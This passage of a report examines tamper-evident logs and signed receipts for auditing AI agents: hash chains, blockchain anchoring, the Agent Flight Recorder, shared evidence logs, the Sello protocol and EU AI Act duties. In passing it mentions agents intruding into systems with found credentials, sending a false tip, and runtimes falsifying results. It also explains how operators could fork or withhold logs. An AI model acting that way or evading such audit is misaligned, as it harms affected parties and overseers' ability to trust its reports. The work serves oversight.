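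Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such a log for agents, cites Crosby and Wallach's finding that the proof for a log of 80 million events takes 3 KB. The best-known example of this kind of log is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates used to authenticate websites. Its software can also prove that a newer version of a log extends an older one without rewriting it.

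### Who keeps the root

Anyone who has the eight entries can compute a root. If the operator keeps the only copies of the entries and the root, it can edit entry 3, compute a new root and present that as the original. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that the auditor still has to trust the operator if a log stays within the operator's own systems. The operator therefore has to give the root to someone it can't force to alter that copy, before it has a reason to change the log.

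That could be a customer, a timestamping authority that signs the root together with the time, or a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers copy and check so that no single party can easily rewrite it. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling agents' actions, uses timestamps and plans to get them from providers whose seals have a legal presumption of integrity in the EU. It also claims that auditors could verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can hold only for decisions that reached the log, because no hash depends on an action that nobody recorded.

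Zhao and colleagues would test a claim of complete logging against a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail gateway's. Every email that the gateway delivered for the agent should have an entry in the agent's log, and every email in the log should appear in the gateway's records. They also think no audit can confirm that a log is "tamper-proof", since a hash can reveal a change but can't prevent one.

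### Eight fields for each action

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) apply these techniques to agents that take thousands of actions over hours or days. They argue that the main danger in such tasks is a wrong sequence of actions, so an investigator needs to know what the agent had read, which rules the runtime checked and whether a person approved. Their prototype intercepts each tool call and records eight fields. In the invented example below, a coding agent was supposed to clear a test database but was connected to the live one.

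| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Delete the table "customers" |
| Policy evaluation | The rules checked, their version and the verdict | Destructive-command rule, version 4: ask a person |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what they were shown | Dana, 14:02, "Clear the test data?" |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | Delete the table "customers" |
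| Effects | The result, error or change of state | Table deleted |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the sources the agent used, and the type of environment | Settings file; live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | Agent build 2.1 |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent requested the action, and with what authority | None |

This entry would show that Dana approved something different from what happened. A log containing only the command and its result would not.

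The recorder omits the model's reasoning by design, because reasoning varies between models, may contain private information and is sometimes covered by contracts that forbid logging it. The omission can help reviewers, since Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of the Mythos 5 run when it was not shown the reasoning. But it also loses evidence. The same monitor caught the research model's intrusion only because the model had written about it.

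### Anchoring and checking

The recorder links all entries in a hash chain. It also groups them into "epochs", of 100 entries each in the main tests, and builds a Merkle tree for each epoch. It combines the tree's root, M_t, with the result for the previous epoch:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

The epoch root, R_t, depends on every earlier epoch. When an epoch closes, the recorder sends R_t and a hash of the previous epoch root to a blockchain, where a small program stores them with the sender's address, the epoch number and the time. This step is called anchoring. The entries never go on the blockchain.

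The recorder encrypts the full content of each action and keeps it separately from a short record that contains the content's hash. An auditor who wants to check the database deletion then does the following:

1. Decrypt the content with a key from the operator, hash it, and compare the result with the hash in the short record.
2. Hash the short record and combine it with the seven hashes that a proof for 100 entries requires, which gives M_t.
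3. Combine M_t with the previous epoch root to get R_t, and compare that with the value on the blockchain.
4. Check that each anchor correctly refers to the one before it.

Each action has its own encryption key, so the operator can reveal three actions out of a thousand and keep the rest private. Erasing an action is harder because the software derives its key from a key for the epoch. The researchers warn that destroying only the action's key is therefore not enough. By their formulas, the software derives the epoch key from a master secret in the same way, so the operator would have to destroy or replace that secret too.

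Besides the root, the auditor needs the content, the proof and the correct blockchain address. The root can't restore a lost entry. The operator publishes its address separately, so "no pre-agreement", the advantage that Bindschaedler and colleagues claim for blockchains, applies only to where the root is kept.

### Attacks the recorder detected

The researchers altered a log of 10,000 entries in four ways, at ten positions each. In a "fork", the operator shows different people two histories that begin the same way and then diverge. The table gives the share of attacks detected as the researchers added each layer.

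| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain detected 90% of the changes because one of the ten chosen positions was the final entry, and no later entry contains its hash. The chain would miss a change at a random position in this log only once in 10,000 times.

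The 100% figures for Merkle trees offer limited reassurance, because the researchers assume an intruder who has taken over the agent's computer. If the roots are also on that computer, the intruder can edit an entry and recompute the chain, the trees and the roots. The result is a fork, a second history with no internal contradictions, and only anchoring detected forks. The first three rows therefore mostly show how well each layer detects changes by an intruder who doesn't recompute all the hashes. Each test ran once, and the outcomes follow from how hashes work, so the experiment mainly checks that the software does what its design requires.

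### Time, storage and money

The full recorder took about 48 microseconds for a typical entry and stored 512 bytes. A plain log took 20 microseconds and stored 272 bytes, so the protection adds about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one entry in a hundred took 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to close the epoch and sign the anchor. These delays matter little compared with the time taken by a tool call that uses a disk or network. The figures come from artificial workloads. A check on five real runs of SWE-agent found a similar pattern, but the runs contained only 38 events.

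The researchers estimated the cost of anchoring by measuring the computation on a test blockchain and multiplying it by assumed prices. They compared Ethereum with a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum in batches. The table covers 100,000 entries at one a second, or about 28 hours of work.

| Entries per epoch | Longest wait for an anchor | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
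|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Halving the wait doubles the cost. On layer 2 this hardly matters, while on Ethereum it would be prohibitive for most uses.

Many operators don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for an internal audit, and that a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when both sides of a dispute already accept one. The blockchain is for disputes between organisations that have no intermediary they both accept, for example when one company's agent gives a task to another's and the result causes harm. The researchers did not test the alternatives.

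The researchers also tested how easily an investigator could find the relevant entries. A text search for the rule check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the policy field returned only the correct entry. The researchers had planted the failure and written the queries themselves. The improvement comes from naming the fields, not from hashing them. Named fields may still be more useful in practice than hashing, since intact records don't help if nobody finds the relevant entry.

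### Before the anchor

Suppose the agent has taken 250 actions and the blockchain holds roots for only the first 200. An intruder who takes over the computer now can edit, delete or reorder entries 201 to 250, recompute their hashes and let the recorder anchor the result. The auditor's checks will all pass. A dishonest operator can do the same, and can delay the anchor to gain time unless somebody outside is watching for delays. If the recorder closes an epoch only after a set number of entries, an agent that stops at 250 leaves its last 50 entries exposed indefinitely.

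Anchoring preserves an entry whether it is true or false. If a tool reports that it deleted report.txt when it did not, the recorder hashes and anchors the false statement. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can trust new entries to be true after an intruder has taken over the computer. Dai and colleagues had a runtime write false entries, and anchoring would not have exposed them because their hashes were correct from the beginning.

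An anchor commits the operator to one account before the operator knows what other evidence will appear. If the log omits an email that the recipient later produces, the operator can't add the missing entry without detection. This makes comparing the log with outside records more informative.

The recorder also can't detect an action that bypasses it, and the researchers say that completeness is not a goal. For future work, they suggest running the tool gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running. An auditor could then check that the operator hadn't disabled the recording, though other routes around the gateway might remain.

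### A log that agents read too

The flight recorder's log is for investigators, and the agent never needs to read it. He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, propose that several agents draw their beliefs from one shared log. Their design, Epistemic State Replication, is for agents that jointly manage something like a company's cloud servers. They describe what each agent knows as a pair:

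K = (L, B)

The evidence log, L, holds measurements, transactions and other events. All agents share it, and software can only add to it. Each agent also has its own set of beliefs, B, which includes its summaries and plans. Each belief is listed with the log entries and earlier beliefs that justify it. A note reading "report.txt deleted" would have to cite the entry with the blank terminal, so another agent or an auditor could see how little evidence supported it.

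Before an agent acts, a majority of the group's validators (programs that check actions against a policy) must approve the action. Afterward, the system logs the observed result and adds the new beliefs to the agent's set. The validators then check whether these beliefs are compatible with the other agents' beliefs. Agents also send each other their main conclusions with references to the evidence, which takes much less space than sending their full reasoning.

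In He and Yu's example of what the references are for, a network fault leads an agent to believe that Database-3 has crashed. The agent shuts the database down and concludes that all traffic should go to Database-1. If engineers restart Database-3 but leave the agent's memory unchanged, the agent still believes that the database has crashed and shuts it down again. The paper's rollback procedure removes the false belief and every belief that depends on it. If a dependent belief also has other support, the system tries to derive it again from that support alone.

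The design covers seven kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Crash | An agent stops running |
| Stale evidence | An agent's copy of the log lacks the latest entries |
| Hallucinated premise | An agent asserts something that no entry supports |
| Poisoned belief | A wrong belief spreads from one agent to others |
| Model divergence | Two agents draw different conclusions from the same entries |
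| Validator error | A validator approves an unsafe action or blocks a safe one |
| Failed action | An update crashes a server, so the system must undo the update and the beliefs behind it |

This list omits false log entries. He and Yu treat the log as the single source of truth and trust the software that maintains it. If a monitoring tool wrongly logs that Database-3 has crashed, every agent reads the same error, so a majority vote offers little protection. It would be safer to log only that the database did not answer, which is true, and leave the explanation to the agents. Copies on several machines protect the log against changes, but an outsider who doesn't trust the owner of those machines would still want an anchored root.

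He and Yu also prove a limit on how far two agents' beliefs drift apart. Suppose each exchange of conclusions multiplies their disagreement by at most γ, which is less than 1, while new errors add at most δ on average. In the long run, the average disagreement is then at most

δ ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, for example, the limit is 0.25. He and Yu admit that the assumption about γ is strong and doesn't hold for language models in general. The result also concerns agreement and not truth, since two agents can agree on a mistake.

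The experimental evidence is very limited. Five agents, built on models from 2024 such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, managed 100 simulated services. The researchers created network faults that made a working database appear to have crashed, then undid the agents' responses. When the researchers restored only the database, the agents made an average of 6.4 further errors per fault. When the researchers also removed the agents' false belief that it had crashed, the average was 0.15. The group completed 12.4 decisions a second when agents shared only their conclusions, compared with 2.6 when they shared their full reasoning.

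All these numbers come from one recorded run. He and Yu did not keep the prompts, the model settings or the fault rate, and they describe the results as illustrative. They also planted the false belief, whereas a working system would first have to find it. An agent that checked whether Database-3 was responding before shutting it down might have avoided many of the same errors, but they did not test that.

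### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, including some agents, to keep logs. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, so an agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, while one that tidies a folder would not. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The provider develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer uses it.

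The article prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article leaves open whether logs must include tool results or approvals. Zhao and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

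*Article 19*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control. Financial institutions keep their logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

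A six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. Anthropic discovered the January incident with Claude Opus 4.6 only in August, and by then a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the evidence.

None of the three articles requires tamper evidence. They don't mention hashes, signatures or an outside copy, so an ordinary log that the operator can edit could satisfy their wording. The Act has separate cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, and technical standards may eventually require more.

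The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready, but left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices. For some of these products, the Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where product law gives equivalent protection.

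A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If it is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

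## Sello: receipts signed by the service the agent called

Sello (Spanish for "seal" or "stamp") is a protocol for records of an agent's actions, signed by the services the agent calls. A developer working alone proposed it in May 2026. When an agent sends an email, for example, the mail service could sign a record of the message for the agent's owner. The owner would then have an account of the agent's work that neither the agent nor its operator wrote.

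Suppose a company hires an operator to run an agent, and a stranger receives the staff's passport details by email. The operator's log doesn't show the message. Anchoring the log's root wouldn't help the company settle the dispute, because the operator could have left the message out from the start. The mail service has no obvious stake in the outcome, and it must have handled the message to deliver it.

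### One call through the protocol

Sello uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt data with the owner's public key but only the owner's private key can decrypt it. The agent carries an authorisation token, a piece of text that shows services what the agent may do. The token contains the owner's public key and can list the logs to use. Its issuer signs the whole token, so if the agent or the operator replaces the key, the signature no longer matches.

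Suppose the agent asks a calendar service to create an event:

1. The service checks the issuer's signature on the token.
2. It creates the event, or refuses.
3. It writes a short record of what it did.
4. It encrypts the record with the owner's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted record with its own private key.
6. It sends the result, the receipt, to a log.
7. The log returns a proof that it has added the receipt.

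The log is public and uses a Merkle tree. Independent witnesses co-sign its root, so whoever runs the log can't quietly rewrite it.

The service calculates the parts of the receipt as follows:

r = SHA-256(token)

c = Encrypt(K_owner, body, header)

s = Sign(k_service, header ‖ c)

K_owner is the owner's public key and k_service is the service's private key. The receipt consists of the header (which contains r), the encrypted body c, and the signature s. The encryption also depends on the header, so decryption fails if someone pairs the body with a different header.

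| Field | Part of the receipt | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the service's key | Header | Anyone |
| Token reference, r | Header | Anyone |
| Address of the log | Header | Anyone |
| Kind of action, such as "create event" | Body | The owner |
| Hash of the input | Body | The owner |
| Hash of the output | Body | The owner |
| The service's own timestamp | Body | The owner |

To find the receipts, the owner hashes the token and queries each trusted log for entries, using the hash as the reference. For each entry, the owner checks that the log address matches the log that returned it and that the log's proof fits the witnessed root. The owner then looks up the service's public key in a signed directory, checks the signature and decrypts the body. The owner rejects a receipt that fails any of these steps.

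The body contains only hashes of the input and output, so if the agent used an outside storage service to delete report.txt, the receipt would show that the service handled a deletion but would not name the file. As with Basu's receipts, the owner could check the filename only by hashing the expected request.

The receipts are therefore most useful alongside the agent's transcript. The owner can hash each result in the transcript and compare it with the service's hash. The hashes would differ if a runtime changed a failing result to a pass before recording it, as Dai and colleagues made theirs do. This check works only for results from outside services that issue receipts.

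The agent can't decrypt its own receipts, so they don't help it act. A stranger who is harmed can't read them without the owner's cooperation. Sello suggests encrypting each receipt so that a regulator can read it too, but doesn't implement this.

Anyone can also use the public headers to see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token, though not who owns the agent. A competitor that works out whose token it is could follow that company's dealings with airlines or banks without reading the receipt bodies.

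### Four properties and three neighbours

The author requires four properties: the receiving service signs the receipt, the service encrypts it to a key that the token binds to the owner, a public log with witnesses stores it, and the owner can find it using the token. The table gives the author's scores for Sello and three similar systems.

| System | Service signs | Encrypted to the owner | Public log | Owner can find it by token |
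|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sello | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signet | No | Partly | No | No |
| AgentROA | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agent Receipts | No | No | No | No |

The author chose the properties and scored the systems, so it isn't surprising that only Sello has all four. The "no" for Signet in the first column is also debatable. Prismer-AI, which develops Signet, describes an option in which the server checks the agent's signed request and then signs its own response. It recommends this "when you control both sides", where the second signature adds little independence, but an outside service could use the same option. Pkg Stats' *sello*, a copy of the Sello project's documentation, acknowledges that Signet co-signs responses but criticises it for leaving the receipts in storage that the operator controls. The operator could then withhold an unfavourable receipt, which Sello's public log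 is meant to prevent.

*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) instead puts a gateway between the agent and the services it calls. The gateway enforces a signed policy and issues a receipt for each decision. It runs outside the agent's process, so the agent has less chance to influence it, but the operator still runs it. Its advantage is that it can cover every outgoing call, including calls to services that don't support receipts.

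Agent Receipts also has the agent's side sign the records. PyPI's *Python SDK for the Agent Receipts protocol* describes an investigator using them after an incident to find out what an agent did overnight, in what order, and whether each action succeeded. This works well when the investigator trusts the platform that signed the records.

### Why the time comes from the log

Sello uses the time at which the log added a receipt to decide whether the key had been revoked, because a service, or a thief who steals its key, can write any time in the receipt itself. Suppose a thief steals a key on 1 June and the directory lists it as revoked from 5 June. On 10 June the thief forges a receipt dated 20 May, and the log adds it the same day. The owner rejects the forgery because the log added it after the key was revoked. Genuine receipts that the log added before 5 June stay valid.

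A forgery logged on 3 June would still pass. Moving the revocation date back to 1 June would exclude it, but would also exclude the service's genuine receipts from those four days. Owners may use a copy of the directory that is up to 24 hours old, so they can keep accepting forgeries for up to a day after the revocation appears.

The log's timestamp only approximates the time of the action, because a service can answer the agent at once and send the receipt to the log in the background. Receipts from two services may therefore be logged in the opposite order to the calls. If a service crashes before sending a receipt, the receipt could be lost.

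### The cost of a receipt

The author timed the cryptography on an ordinary laptop, in ten runs of 1,000 receipts each. Creating a receipt typically took the service about 0.45 milliseconds, and checking one took the owner about 0.28 milliseconds. A service handling 1,000 calls a second would use a little under half a processor core on receipts, and an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Each receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the request's size, because it contains only hashes of the data.

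These figures exclude network delay because the test used a simulated log on the same machine. The time to reach a public log depends on who runs it, but the agent doesn't have to wait if submission happens in the background. Given these figures, computing time is unlikely to stop a service from issuing receipts.

### Whom the owner has to trust

Sello's main security claim is that even someone who controls both the agent and the operator can't forge a receipt. This holds only while the services keep their signing keys safe and the directory lists the right public keys. The directory is currently a single signed file, which the author calls a stopgap.

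The owner also has to keep the decryption key. Anyone who steals it can read the receipts, and an owner who loses it can never read the old ones again.

The token's issuer matters too. If the operator can obtain a second token without the owner's knowledge, the owner won't search for its reference. The owner could download the whole log and try the private key on every entry, but that would fail if the second token contained someone else's encryption key.

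A service can lie, alone or together with the operator. The author proposes comparing receipts from several services. If a hotel signs a receipt for a booking that never happened, the payment service should have no matching payment. The comparison works only if at least one honest service would have taken part in the real event and normally issues receipts. According to a draft format for two-signature receipts, posted with the IETF, even two valid signatures don't rule out collusion between the signers.

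The hotel may also be a party to the dispute. If it claims the agent accepted a non-refundable rate, its receipt only records that claim in a form nobody can alter later. Sello's argument for independence is strongest for services like the mail provider, which have little to gain from either outcome.

Services can also sign the same event twice. The owner's software treats two receipts as duplicates if they have the same service, token, kind of action, hashes and time to the second. Two identical payments in the same second would therefore count as one if the payment service gave the same response to both. Most payment services probably return a different transaction number for each payment, which would prevent the receipts from matching.

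### Six receipts for ten calls

Suppose an agent organising a staff trip makes ten calls, each to a different service. Six of the services, including the airline and the hotel, issue receipts. The other four, including the mail service, don't. The agent emails the staff's passport details to the wrong address. When the owner searches the log, they find six receipts that pass every check. The receipts don't show that the agent made four other calls, one of which was the harmful email.

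| What happened | Receipts the owner gets | Receipts that verify | Receipts missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent called only the six services | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The agent called ten services, and six issued receipts | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| The agent called ten services, all ten issued receipts, and the log returned six | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The owner sees the same thing in every row, just as a terminal can be blank whether or not report.txt still exists. Each check tests one receipt against its own signature and proof, but does not test whether another receipt is missing.

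*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines "agent nonrepudiation" for a chosen class of actions. The record must contain an entry for every action in that class, and each entry must establish which agent acted, the action's input and output, and its position in the session. Afterwards nobody, including the operator, can deny or change any of these without a verifier noticing and locating the change.

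The record of the trip fails if the class is "every call to an outside service", because four calls have no entry. It comes much closer to passing if the class is "calls to the six services that issue receipts", though the order may still be uncertain. But that narrower class leaves out the email the owner most needs to know about.

Sello acknowledges this problem and describes three ways to deal with a log that withholds receipts. The log could sign a statement that its answer includes every match up to a certain point. The owner could download the whole log and search it locally. Or services could send each receipt to several logs, so that hiding it would require all of them to withhold it. These measures help in the third row of the table but find nothing more in the second, because the other four receipts don't exist.

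Widespread adoption would help, but it would have to be nearly universal to cover whole tasks. If each call in a ten-call task independently has a 60% chance of going to a service that issues receipts, all ten calls have receipts in only about 0.6% of tasks. With a 95% chance per call, that share rises to about 60%. An agent or operator with something to hide can also choose a service that doesn't take part.

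The Sello paper sketches a further remedy in which certain services would issue a "heartbeat" receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent called them. A gap in the heartbeats would suggest that somebody was blocking receipts. But the airline's heartbeats would continue normally even if the agent sent its email through a service outside the scheme.

Sello would produce no receipt for the owner for some of the worst actions, because they wouldn't involve the token. Mythos 5 used credentials it had found in a security company's systems to get further into them, and Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip through a public web form. In neither case would the receiving system have had a token specifying whose key to use.

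### Compared with receipts from the runtime

A runtime like the one Basu describes would have issued ten receipts for the trip, because all ten calls pass through it. An operator can start using it immediately, without help from the mail service or the restaurant. But the operator could delete the receipt for the email or never create it.

The runtime's ten receipts are more useful to an owner who trusts the operator but worries that the model will misreport its work. If the owner doubts the operator, the six receipts from the services are better evidence, even though they don't cover the email.

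The owner can compare the runtime's log with the receipts. If the hotel signed a receipt for a booking that the log leaves out, either the log is incomplete or the receipt is false. A payment that appears in the log but has no receipt is harder to judge. If the payment service issues receipts for 99% of its calls, a missing receipt is 100 times as likely if the payment never happened as if it did. The owner can learn nothing from a missing restaurant receipt, because the restaurant never issues them.

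An operator can make the same calculation. It knows which services issue receipts, so it can keep its log accurate for those six and falsify the entries for the rest. The owner could prevent this by allowing the agent to reach only participating services, but if the operator enforces that restriction, the owner is trusting the operator again.

### Why a service would take part

Sello's author says adoption in 2026 is zero and sees no reason for a service to issue receipts without outside pressure. A signed receipt may even be a liability, since a customer could use it against the service.

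The Sello paper cites the logging duties in the EU AI Act as a possible source of regulatory pressure. These duties seem unlikely to create that pressure as the law stands, because a calendar service that merely receives a call from an agent is normally neither the provider nor the deployer of a high-risk system.

Payment offers a more direct incentive. Companies are developing ways for agents to pay for services, and such a system could withhold payment until the service issues a receipt. The author also suggests that services that issue receipts could charge more, but only if customers value receipts enough to pay for them.

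Software packaging offers a precedent for platforms issuing signed records by default. PyPI's *Sello Python SDK* shows that the files of Sello's own Python package come with a statement of their origin. The build service GitHub Actions signed the statement, PyPI verified it, and a transparency log recorded it. Software registries have a much stronger reason to do this than a restaurant's booking page does, because a forged package can harm a registry's users.

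Sello offers software for two programming languages, and a developer can add receipts by wrapping each function that an agent may call. The project has changed little since the summer, and in November 2026 PyPI still listed the Python version from June. Pkg Stats lists two important parts as future work: checking proofs from Rekor, a public log for software signatures, and managing services' identities in production. No service appears to have announced that it uses the protocol.

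### Standards since May 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has finished some of the parts that a system like Sello needs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF published in June, defines how services can register signed statements in public logs. A standard format for proofs from such logs followed on 30 June, according to IETF slides from July. The slides also show that a third document, on how software communicates with these logs, is awaiting publication. Sello's author sees this third document as a step towards logs that can certify that the answer to a search is complete.

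None of these documents defines a receipt for an agent's action. Several people have proposed one in individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless a new version is submitted. The AgentROA draft expired on 17 October. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, compares seven other proposals and adds an eighth, in which software beside the agent signs each record and an auditor can check the records offline. Sahu says such a log does not necessarily show everything the agent did.

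The drafts differ in what they record. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) covers the decision to allow or refuse a call. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) expressly excludes any claim that the recorded inputs were true or that a physical effect occurred. Another draft, posted with the IETF, sets a higher standard by requiring that omissions be detectable and that an auditor be able to check the records without the operator's cooperation. According to Sahu, its scheme numbers the records and gives them to an independent custodian. A gap in the numbering would reveal a deleted record, but not an action that never received a number.

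Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF session on auditing agents in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, and the IETF declined on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) continued the work in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, which was still an individual draft when they revised it in September. At a July session on how agents communicate, participants supported forming a working group but not its proposed scope (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*). A service that wanted to issue receipts that autumn therefore had to choose a format whose draft specification might expire within months.
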